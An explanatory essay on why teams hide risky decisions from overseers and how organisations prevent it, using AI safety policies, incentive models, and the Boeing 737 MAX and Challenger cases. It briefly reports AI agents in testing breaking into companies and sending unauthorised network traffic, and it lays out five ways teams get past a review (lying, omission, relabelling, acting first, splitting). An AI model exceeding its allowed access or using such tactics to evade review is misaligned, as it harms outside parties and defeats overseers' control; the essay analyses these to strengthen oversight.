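# Why a project team might hide risky decisions from its overseers, and how organisations prevent unilateral high-stakes choices

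## What does it mean for a team to bypass its overseers?

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems make some decisions whose worst outcomes would mainly harm people outside the company. Several of these companies have written safety policies for such decisions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists internal and external oversight among the features they share. Oversight means that someone other than the developers (such as a safety group, a board committee, an outside evaluator or a government office) reviews a risky step and can sometimes forbid it. A team bypasses its overseers when it takes the step without them, or when it gets their agreement by withholding information they needed.

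Banks, hospitals and universities have the same problem as AI organisations, and most of the vocabulary fits them just as well.

### Six terms

A *project team* consists of the people who build or run a system and want a given step taken, including the executives who back them. For example, it includes the engineers who train a new model and the vice-president who has promised customers a launch in March.

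An *oversight body* is any person or group with the formal right to review, refuse or reverse the team's decision. For example, a hospital ethics committee can turn down a surgeon's clinical trial.

A *reserved decision* is one that the rules forbid the team to take without the oversight body's consent. The idea is common in company law. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board*, a guidance note for British directors, quotes the UK Corporate Governance Code's call for a formal schedule of matters that only the board may decide, with management free to decide the rest. Universities have similar rules. Under the University of Minnesota's *Reservation and Delegation of Authority* (2026), the president may dismiss most senior officers alone, but needs the board's approval to dismiss the general counsel, the university's chief lawyer, and has no power to dismiss the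 chief auditor.

*Concealment* means knowingly keeping an oversight body from getting information it needs to judge a decision. A builder who plasters over a cracked beam before an inspection conceals the crack only if they knew it was there.

*Unilateral action* is a step that one person or group takes on its own judgment, even though others share the consequences. For example, a biologist might post the genome of a dangerous virus online because she believes the benefit to vaccine research outweighs the danger. Unilateral action need not be secret, since she may sign the post.

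A *faction* is a subgroup inside an organisation that acts together outside the agreed procedure. For example, two managers and an engineer might privately agree to start a job on a holiday weekend, when nobody will be checking. Most of the project team may know nothing about it.

### Which decisions carry the danger

California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on advanced AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's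 control. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it, so the dangerous decisions begin well before any customer sees a product.

Risky decisions about an AI model begin with training, the long computation in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Somebody decides to start a training run, and somebody then decides to let it continue, even if only by not stopping it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has come to treat the decision to continue as one that needs its own justification. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward.

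Teams that test a model must decide whether to switch off its safeguards. Doing so can be reasonable, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the July 2026 test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that Claude was running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions when it hacked three companies during testing. Neither admission is evidence of concealment, but both show that a team's choice of test settings can affect other companies.

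Both episodes involved agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Running agents and connecting them to a network are therefore separate decisions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had concluded by November 2026 that frontier training should have no live internet access.

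Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the company, mainly for AI research, and some never to be released. Employees at OpenAI, for example, can give an internal model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Outsiders see little of this because most legal duties apply only when a company offers a system externally, a gap that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes. SB 53 narrows the gap somewhat by requiring large developers to describe how they review risks before they use a model extensively in-house. They must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk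 from internal use to the state, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

A release makes the model available to people outside the company, and it gets the most attention. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, may already have made it inevitable.

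A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A company can usually withdraw a product it hosts on its own computers, but it cannot withdraw weights once others have copied them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights or sharing them with a partner is therefore one of the hardest decisions in this field to reverse.

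Not reporting an incident, the last item on the list, is a choice once someone inside the company knows what happened, even though it looks like inaction. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

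### Five ways past a review

Suppose a company's rules say that only its safety board can approve the release of a new model. A new model has passed six tests but failed the seventh, which checks whether it helps with biological weapons, and the project team wants to release it by Friday.

The team could lie and tell the board that the model passed all seven tests. Lying is the clearest way to escape review and probably the riskiest for those who do it, since somebody can later compare their statements with the test log. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

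The team could instead report the six passes and leave out the seventh test. Every sentence in the report would be true. This kind of omission is harder to prove, because a report has to leave out nearly everything and the team can always say it thought the missing item was unimportant. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with the EU's AI Act, seems intended to address this problem. Developers who sign it promise to report all relevant evaluation results, along with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the team can't choose its best examples.

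Relabelling changes a decision's category without changing the facts. The team calls the new model an update to the old one, and updates do not go to the board. Most rules are open to this because somebody has to decide what counts as new. SB 53 leaves it to each large developer to say in its published framework how it determines that a modified model has changed enough to need fresh disclosures. Its definition of "deploy" also excludes giving a model to a third party when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that passed off a broad commercial launch as an evaluation would therefore owe no transparency report if the label were accepted. The European code is stricter because it lists changes that can reopen an assessment whatever the team calls them, including further training, access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use.

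A team can also bypass its overseers by acting first and telling them later. It might release a model on Friday and brief the board fully and truthfully on Monday. The board must then decide whether to withdraw a product that customers are already using, which is much harder to vote for than a delay. If the decision is irreversible, the briefing is worthless as a check. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such decisions exists only if someone can still prevent them. However, late reporting is not always concealment. The European code allows a developer to deliver its full safety report to regulators up to 15 business days late if they consider the developer to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The Friday release is a bypass because the rules required consent beforehand and the team knew it.

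The fifth way is splitting. If a rule applies only above a certain size, a team can take the step in pieces that each fall below it. SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer might spend 6 × 10^25 operations on an original run, 3 × 10^25 on a later round of reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on further adjustments. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above it. The legislature closed this gap by requiring developers to add later training to the original run. Thresholds based on the number of users or the tools a model may use need to count cumulative totals too. Triggers based on elapsed time also help, because a team can't avoid them by dividing up the work. The European code, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows developers to define the trigger points for lighter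 evaluations by elapsed time as well as by computing power, stage of development or user access. Intent is very hard to establish in cases of splitting, since engineers also have good reasons to break work into small steps.

### Mistakes and open defiance

All five of these involve knowledge, and a team that lacks it is doing something different, even if the paperwork looks identical. Rosenbacke and colleagues, relying on a brief from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. If that account is right, nobody hid the danger during those two months, because nobody had yet understood it, though one can still ask whether the engineers should have passed on the raw observation. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security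 Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises a similar case from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. By the company's own account, an error left a test environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable access.

SB 53 exempts a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless assurance can therefore break the law even though it is not concealment.

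In open defiance, by contrast, the team tells the board that it will go ahead despite a refusal, and does so. The team is taking a decision reserved for the board, which may be just as dangerous, but the board knows about it and can discipline people, go to the regulator or resign in public. A lawful override is easily mistaken for defiance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, safety advisers make recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Leaders can therefore reject the advisers' advice after hearing it without bypassing anyone. They do bypass the advisers if they approve a release after hiding test results from them, because the advisers are entitled to review the evidence even though they can't block the release.

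### Who oversees whom

That example has three levels, and the usual chain has five. The European code similarly spreads responsibility across operational teams, executives, a board or other independent body, and internal and external auditors. It also recommends that the executive who monitors risk not run research or product development.

| Level | As overseer | As project team |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and product managers | None in this chain | Ask the safety reviewers to clear a model |
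| Safety reviewers | Question the engineers' results | Defend their recommendation to the executives |
| Executives | Approve or reject the step | Justify the decision to the board committee |
| Board committee | Questions the executives | Answers for the company to outside authorities |
| Outside authorities | Question the company | Answer to legislatures, courts and the public |

"Project team" and "oversight body" are roles in a relationship, and the same person can hold both. An executive may demand complete test results from her engineers, then show the board a single reassuring slide. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) treats the relationship between the board and the executives as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and knows more than the party it acts for. Rosenbacke and colleagues extend the same analysis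 in both directions, from users who rely on developers up to a public that relies on its government.

Each level also relies on what the level below reports, so hiding something at one level misleads every level above it. If the engineers hide the seventh test, the reviewers will clear the model in good faith, the executives will approve it, the board will be satisfied, and the regulator will receive a false report from people who believe it. If the executives hide the test instead, the engineers will know the truth but the board won't. An investigator therefore has to find out between which levels the information was withheld, and who on either side knew.

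## Why would a team choose to hide a risky decision?

Concealing a decision, unlike failing to notice a danger, is a choice. Economists analyse it like any other choice, by assuming that people compare what they expect to gain by telling the overseer with what they expect to gain by keeping quiet. This can't explain every case, since some people won't deceive a colleague whatever they stand to gain. But it helps identify what discourages honesty in an organisation, which the organisation can often change.

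### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Take again the team whose AI model failed a test for help with biological weapons, and which wants to release it by Friday. The team can ask the safety board for approval, or it can release the model without asking and conceal the failed test. Let

- B be the team's gain from the release, in profit, bonuses or prestige
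- hl be the expected harm from the release that the team itself bears (one symbol: h for harm, l for local)
- a be the chance that the board approves if the team asks
- d be the cost of the delay that asking causes
- q be the chance that somebody later detects the concealment
- P be the penalty the team suffers in that case.

Asking first is worth a(B − hl) − d to the team, because it gets the benefit of the release only if the board approves but pays for the delay either way. Hiding is worth B − hl − qP, because the team gets the benefit for certain and risks the penalty. Hiding therefore pays when

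(1 − a)(B − hl) + d > qP.

A team may hide a risky decision when the benefit of not asking is greater than the penalty it expects. By not asking, the team avoids both a possible refusal and the wait for an answer.

Suppose B = 10, a = 0.6, hl = 1, d = 2 and P = 20. The left side is then 0.4 × 9 + 2 = 5.6, and asking the board is worth 3.4. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected penalty is 4 and hiding is worth 5, so the team hides. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected penalty is 6 and hiding is worth 3, so the team asks. The team is indifferent at q = 0.28. The table shows how this break-even point moves when one number changes and the others stay the same.

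| Change | Left side | Team hides if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 0.28 |
| Gain rises from 10 to 20 | 9.6 | 0.48 |
| Chance of approval falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| Cost of delay falls from 2 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| Harm to the team rises from 1 to 6 | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Penalty rises from 20 to 40 | 5.6 | 0.14 |

Penalties can only be made so harsh, because an employee can lose a job only once and a company can't pay more than it owns. Organisations can also raise the chance of detection with locks, records and audits, or reduce the delay in getting approval, which is often the easiest change to make. A board that answers within two days gives teams less reason to avoid it than one that meets every other month. Approving every request would remove most of the temptation to avoid the board, but it would also defeat the board's purpose. It is better for the board to publish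 in advance what evidence would satisfy it, so that a team with a safe model can be fairly confident of approval.

A team is less likely to take reckless risks or hide them if it would be harmed when things go wrong. Levitt and Snyder (1997) remark in *Is no news bad news?* that nobody needs to worry about an airline pilot's willingness to report a fault, because the pilot flies with the passengers. They add that if we doubted the mechanic, we could put the mechanic on the plane too.

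The inequality has no term for harm to anyone outside the team, so the size of that harm doesn't affect the team's choice. Suppose the release carries an expected harm to the public of 100. Its total value to everyone is then 10 − 1 − 100 = −91, and no sensible board would allow it. But at q = 0.2 the team still compares 5.6 for hiding with 4 for not hiding, so it hides.

Danger to outsiders can make concealment more attractive. A competent board is less likely to approve a more dangerous release, so a falls and the left side grows. Legal liability can work in the opposite direction by making P rise with the damage done, but only if the team expects somebody to trace the damage back to it and has enough money or freedom to lose. Neither a company nor its managers could come close to paying for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

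The team could also go to the board and leave out the failed test. It would face the delay either way, so concealment would only improve its chance of approval. If omitting the test raises that chance from 0.6 to 1, the gain is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and the team hides the test only when q is below 0.18. Other things being equal, omitting the test is therefore less tempting than avoiding the review altogether, but an omission is often harder to detect.

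### The right to decide and the power to decide

So far the chance of approval has been a fixed number, but a team can influence it because the overseers get most of their information from the team. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A safety board that can refuse any release has formal authority. But if it lacks the time or knowledge to judge releases and approves whatever the engineers recommend, the engineers have real authority.

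In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects whose value neither knows at first. Each may investigate, at some cost. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she prefers. If she doesn't, and the subordinate does, he recommends the one that he prefers, and she accepts it for fear of choosing something worse. Suppose she becomes informed with probability 0.2 and he with probability 0.9. She then makes her own choice 20% of the time, and he gets his way in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although she could overrule him in every one. (In the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to choose, and nothing happens.)

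Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. If a product will soon be obsolete, the superior makes only a cursory investigation. They also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate whose project suits only himself might present it late to leave less time for checking. A project team might similarly give its board a four-hundred-page report the day before a release.

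Aghion and Tirole also explain why a subordinate may keep quiet even before he has a project to propose. Telling his superior what he knows makes it easier for her to investigate and overrule him. Suppose he expects her choice to give him 30% of the benefit of his own favourite project, and he has an 80% chance of identifying that favourite himself. He then does better if she stays uninformed. He would tell her if their interests were close enough for the first figure to exceed the second. In the basic model, a subordinate whom nobody can overrule always gains from having a better-informed superior, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in more realistic versions. A superior's power to overrule can therefore discourage a subordinate from sharing the information she needs to use that power well.

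Aghion and Tirole do not recommend tighter supervision in general, because close supervision discourages subordinates from finding good projects. In their model, the best firm always gives its managers somewhat more to supervise than they can comfortably handle. That seems reasonable for choosing products, but it assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, still worth something to the superior. They note that if one of the options would be a serious loss to the superior, she can refuse, when uninformed, to approve anything until the subordinate produces verifiable information that rules that option out. An overseer of dangerous technology has much more reason to do this than to rubber-stamp proposals.

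### Reading silence as bad news

An overseer might hope to prevent hiding by assuming that a test went badly whenever the team says nothing about it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) developed the argument that this suspicion should force nearly full disclosure.

Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1, the most dangerous, to 5, the safest, with each equally likely. The team can withhold its score but can't forge one. If the board treated a withheld score as a 3, the average, every team with a 4 or a 5 would disclose. The withheld scores would then be 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so teams with a 3 would do better to disclose as well. The remaining scores would average 1.5, so teams with a 2 would also disclose. Only teams with a 1 would have nothing to gain by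 disclosing, so the board could infer that any withheld score is a 1.

Inferring bad news from a team's silence assumes that the board knows the team has a result. Ronald Dye explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why this inference can fail: if some teams never ran the test, silence may mean only that there is nothing to report.

Suppose half of all teams haven't run the test. The silent teams then include both these teams, whose models would score 3 on average, and teams hiding a bad result. Teams that scored 1 or 2 stay silent and the rest disclose, so the average score among silent teams is about 2.6. A team with a 2 therefore looks better by staying silent than by disclosing its score. If nine teams in ten have run the test, teams with a 2 disclose and only those with a 1 stay silent. The worst result is the last to be disclosed, and it stays hidden as long as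 a team can plausibly claim not to have run the test. A rule that only requires teams to disclose what they know still allows that excuse and gives them a reason not to run the test. Organisations can remove the excuse by requiring the test and a log that proves it was run.

People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* tested the theory with a simple two-person disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, and receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. Safety board members differ greatly from players in a laboratory game, since they are experts and have far more at stake. But the need for feedback is worrying, because overseers who guard against rare disasters may never learn which silences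 were dangerous.

### Punishing the bearer of bad news

Levitt and Snyder open their analysis of why bad news often fails to reach superiors with a story about the film producer Samuel Goldwyn. After a string of flops, he supposedly asked his staff to tell him what was wrong with him and his studio, "even if it means losing your job".

In one model, an employee works on a project and then privately learns how likely it is to succeed. The employer wants to know too, so that she can cancel a project that is likely to fail. But once she cancels it, nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded, and she loses her best measure of how hard the employee worked. She must therefore pay more to get both effort and honesty. If she could respond in a way that left the outcome visible, such as buying insurance against the failure, she would not have to pay extra for honesty.

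The best contract in the model has three levels of pay. The employee earns most if he says the project should continue and it succeeds, least if he says so and it fails, and something in between if he warns his overseer and she cancels it. Suppose success brings a bonus of 100, failure brings none, and she cancels any project with less than a 30% chance of success. The bonus for a warning then has to be 30. An employee who sees a 20% chance of success expects 20 from continuing and 30 from admitting the problem, so he admits it. One who sees a 50% chance expects 50 from continuing, so he has no reason to give a false warning.

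Levitt and Snyder also find that the employer should promise to continue some projects that she expects to lose money, because people work harder on projects that they expect to survive. If success would gain her as much as failure would cost, a project loses money on average when its chance of success is below 50%, but in this example she cancels only those below 30%. If she can't bind herself to such a promise, she may do better not to ask for warnings at all.

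This advice applies badly to catastrophic risks. In the model, the person who lets a doubtful project continue bears the loss, whereas a safety board that did so would be risking other people's lives. The board should not promise to overlook some of the bad news, but it can reward the team for reporting it. If a team that reports honestly and is refused receives a reward r, the condition for hiding becomes (1 − a)(B − hl − r) + d > qP. With r = 5 and the original numbers, the left side falls to 3.6, and the team tells the truth even when q is only 0.2. If refusal instead damages the team's careers, r is negative. At r = −5, the left side is 7.6, and the team hides even when q is 0.3.

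Punishing concealment therefore has the opposite effect to punishing bad news, though a frightened employee may see little difference between them. Levitt and Snyder describe police departments in which any problem is punished severely, so officers protect themselves and little bad news reaches the top. They contrast this with independent auditors, who have no reason to hide faults they didn't cause. But an auditor who later realises that he missed a fraud has a reason to conceal his own mistake. Rewards also have a limit, because teams would start to bring the board hopeless proposals if they were rewarded more for a refusal than for a release.

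### The reasons teams give

People who bypass a review are more likely to mention a competitor who will finish first than to describe their choice as a bet on q. In the model, a close race makes delay more harmful, and this may also be true in reality. But the team could make the same argument openly and ask the board to decide by tomorrow. The team also has an interest in believing that its rivals are close, so it should probably get a second opinion on that.

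A team may also fear leaks. Every additional person who knows about an unreleased system might tell a journalist or a competitor, so asking for approval adds a risk as well as a delay. That is a good reason to brief three people under strict confidentiality instead of thirty, but not a reason to brief nobody.

Teams may also believe, sometimes correctly, that their overseers don't understand the work. They have little reason to hide a decision from overseers who approve whatever they don't understand, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. They are more tempted when overseers refuse if in doubt, because a team that is sure of its safety evidence will regard the refusal as a mistake. Still, knowing more about a system doesn't entitle engineers to decide how much risk other people should accept from it.

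The most sympathetic reason is that the team believes its project will do good. A team that expects its model to cure diseases may count the patients' benefit as part of its own gain. If that raises B from 10 to 30, the left side of the inequality becomes 0.4 × 29 + 2 = 13.6, and the team hides the decision unless the chance of detection is above 0.68. So altruism can make concealment more likely, at least when the team counts the people it hopes to help but not the people it might hurt. If it counted both, it would often reach the same answer as a careful board and have less reason to hide the decision.

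### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's new, more fuel-efficient aircraft. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 gives the most detailed official account of what Boeing then kept from its regulator, and Boeing accepted its statement of facts as true.

Before American airlines could fly the 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether it was airworthy and how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need. Separate groups, with separate chains of command, made the two decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided on training, could choose "Level B", which a pilot could complete on a tablet in hours, or something stricter such as "Level D", which generally required a full-flight simulator. Simulators cost millions of dollars each, and pilots can't fly paying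 passengers while they train in one. Boeing therefore made it a design objective to need nothing above Level B. It estimated that avoiding simulator training would save it $243.6 million. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* of Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, at least one airline was also entitled to compensation from Boeing if training exceeded Level B.

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made its nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn that airliners perform only in certification tests. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training evaluators that MCAS could activate only in that manoeuvre, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, which includes the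 speeds at which planes take off and land. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness but not the training evaluators, who provisionally chose Level B training in August 2016 without knowing about the change.

By Boeing's account, the chief technical pilot learned that MCAS could activate at low speed on 15 November 2016, when it did so during a simulator session. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Up to that point, then, the two pilots had concealed nothing, but Boeing admitted that they concealed the change afterwards. When one of the evaluators asked about the simulator session, the chief pilot left out the change. A week after the session, he proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the evaluators' draft report because, he said, it operated outside normal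 flight. The Justice Department's (2021) criminal charge against Boeing quotes another email, from January 2017, again asking the FAA to delete mention of MCAS.

The final report didn't mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals and training materials that airlines based on it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air had wanted to train its pilots on MAX simulators, but AviationPros' *Boeing's Former Chief Technical Pilot on 737 MAX Indicted on Fraud Charges* reports messages in which Forkner boasted of talking the airline out of it.

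The incentives at Boeing were quite similar to those in the models. In December 2014 the chief pilot wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders" for costing the company tens of millions of dollars. Levitt and Snyder warn about this sort of penalty for bad news. In November 2016, while discussing a different flight-control change, he wrote that the programme had directed staff not to create any differences from the old plane, and that admitting to one would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. The prosecutors nevertheless concluded that senior management had not facilitated the deception and that it was not pervasive. Their conclusion is compatible with these incentives, because managers can set a target that discourages honesty without asking anyone to lie.

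Prosecutors charged Forkner, the chief pilot, with defrauding Boeing's airline customers by deceiving the FAA, but a federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers left him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat. The statement of facts in which Boeing admitted the deception bound only the company, which had an obvious interest in a settlement that attributed the deception to two technical pilots. Forkner's personal guilt remains unproven, but the evaluators still made their decision on outdated information.

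The 2021 settlement required Boeing to pay $2.51 billion, made up of a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The penalty exactly equalled what Boeing thought it had saved on simulator training. A fine that only takes back the gain deters nobody who sees any chance of escaping detection. The full settlement was about ten times larger than the penalty, but Boeing owed it only after two planes had crashed. Most of it was compensation, and Boeing could count what it had already paid the airlines.

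In exchange, the government agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement's terms. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken them by failing to create and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 prosecutors asked to withdraw the charge in return for another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). O'Connor allowed it that November. He said he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal failed to secure the accountability that passengers' safety required, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

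Some of the families appealed. Their lawyer argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that would have prevented both crashes. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that the company deeply regretted the crashes and had improved its internal processes, and that more than 60 other families supported the deal. On 31 March 2026 the court upheld the dismissal, which left Boeing without a conviction. Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court, in a civil case that August.

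## Can a danger go unreported without anyone deciding to hide it?

According to Boeing, its chief technical pilot at first knew no more about the change to MCAS than the FAA's training evaluators did. So an overseer can lack a vital fact before anyone has lied about it. Psychologists and sociologists have described several ways this happens without anybody weighing the gain from hiding something against the chance of getting caught.

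### Keeping quiet about bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave the name "mum effect" to people's reluctance to pass on unwelcome news. In their experiment, volunteers learned that another participant should phone home about some news, which was either good or bad. The volunteers were more likely to tell the participant which kind it was when it was good. They hadn't caused the bad news and had no job to lose, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation.

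Employees can have other reasons to delay reporting a problem. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, by Mark Keil, Jeff Smith, Charalambos Iacovou and Ronald Thompson in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises their research on how companies report on software projects. In one study, employees were less likely to report a possible problem if they thought they were responsible for it or that there was still time to fix it. An engineer who finds a fault on Tuesday and hopes to repair it by Friday may not feel that she is hiding anything.

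The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence" in 2000, the same reluctance spread across a whole workforce. They argued that employees come to share a belief that raising problems is useless or dangerous. Managers encourage the belief, often unintentionally, when they dislike criticism and assume that they know best. Their article was theoretical and reported no measurements, but an interview by Keil's group suggests how such a belief could start. The interviewee had written many warnings about a project, and the managers took them out to lunch, thanked them and ended their job. Colleagues who hear of such treatment can learn to keep quiet without being ordered to.

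Overseers can also disregard warnings they receive. Keil's group found that people are more likely to ignore bad news from someone who, unlike an auditor or risk manager, has no official role in reporting it. But many of the auditors the group interviewed said executives had played down or ignored their reports too.

### What happens to a warning on its way up

Suppose warnings have to pass through four managers, each of whom forwards 80% of those they receive. Only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reach the top, so more than half are lost even though each manager forwards most of them. If each forwards 90%, about 66% reach the top. For 90% to reach the top, each manager would have to forward more than 97%.

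Managers may also forward a warning but soften it. Say an engineer rates a danger at 10 out of 10, and each of the four managers lowers the rating by a fifth, perhaps because he knows somebody is working on a solution. The rating falls to 8, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. If the board stops projects rated 5 or higher, it will let this one continue, even though each manager could honestly say he passed the warning on.

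A second, separate chain of four managers would raise the chance that a warning arrives from 41% to 65%, assuming the two chains fail independently. If the managers in both chains have the same reason to think the danger is minor, the second chain will probably lose the warning whenever the first does.

### Status reports on software projects

Software project managers regularly tell executives whether work is on schedule. Snow, Keil and Wallace studied 56 experienced managers and found that the managers biased these reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of all reports made the project look better than the manager thought it was, and under 20% made it look worse.

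Some of these managers must have known that they were misleading an executive, which is concealment. Others may have shaded a report believing that the team would catch up before the next one. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) separates a manager's honest misjudgement of a project, called error, from a deliberate slant, called bias, and calls their combined effect distortion. If a project is 60% complete, and its manager thinks it is 70% complete but reports 80%, the error is 10 points, the bias is 10 and the distortion is 20. In the paper's probabilistic model, distortion can be very large and depends heavily on bias. But removing the bias would still leave the error. Keil's group even suggests that pessimists write the most accurate reports, because their pessimism offsets their errors.

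Bias seems to be worst where executives most need the truth. Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 people who had worked on computer systems for government agencies and found more bias in projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. Keil's group found more misreporting when the executive had more power over the reporter's career. Project managers also said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior executive had repeatedly championed.

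Responding to weak control with stricter auditing can backfire. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes projects whose teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors concluded that the teams were dishonest or incompetent and examined them more closely, which made the teams even more defensive. This is consistent with the survey, since controls may work better when teams consider them fair.

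Many of these studies rely on what people say they do, or say they would do in an imaginary case. They also mostly concern late or failing software, and people may be more candid when lives are at risk. Keil's group found that people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report a defective product that could hurt others. But candour from junior staff is not enough if the message changes on its way up, as it did at NASA in January 1986.

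### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, concluded that seals had failed in a joint of the right booster rocket. The seals were two rubber-like rings, called O-rings, that were supposed to keep hot gas from leaking through the joint.

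NASA had four levels of review before a launch, beginning with the companies that built the parts.

| Level | Who | What they knew of the O-ring dispute before launch |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters in Utah | All of it |
| III | Booster managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | Thiokol's advice not to launch, and its reversal |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Nothing |
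| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Nothing |

On 27 January, the forecast of temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit that night, well below freezing, alarmed Thiokol's engineers. When a booster ignites, the gap in the joint widens within a fraction of a second, and the O-ring has to move quickly to keep it sealed, but cold makes the ring stiff. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, he had seen jet-black grease between the two rings, which meant that hot gas had got past the first. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings on that flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

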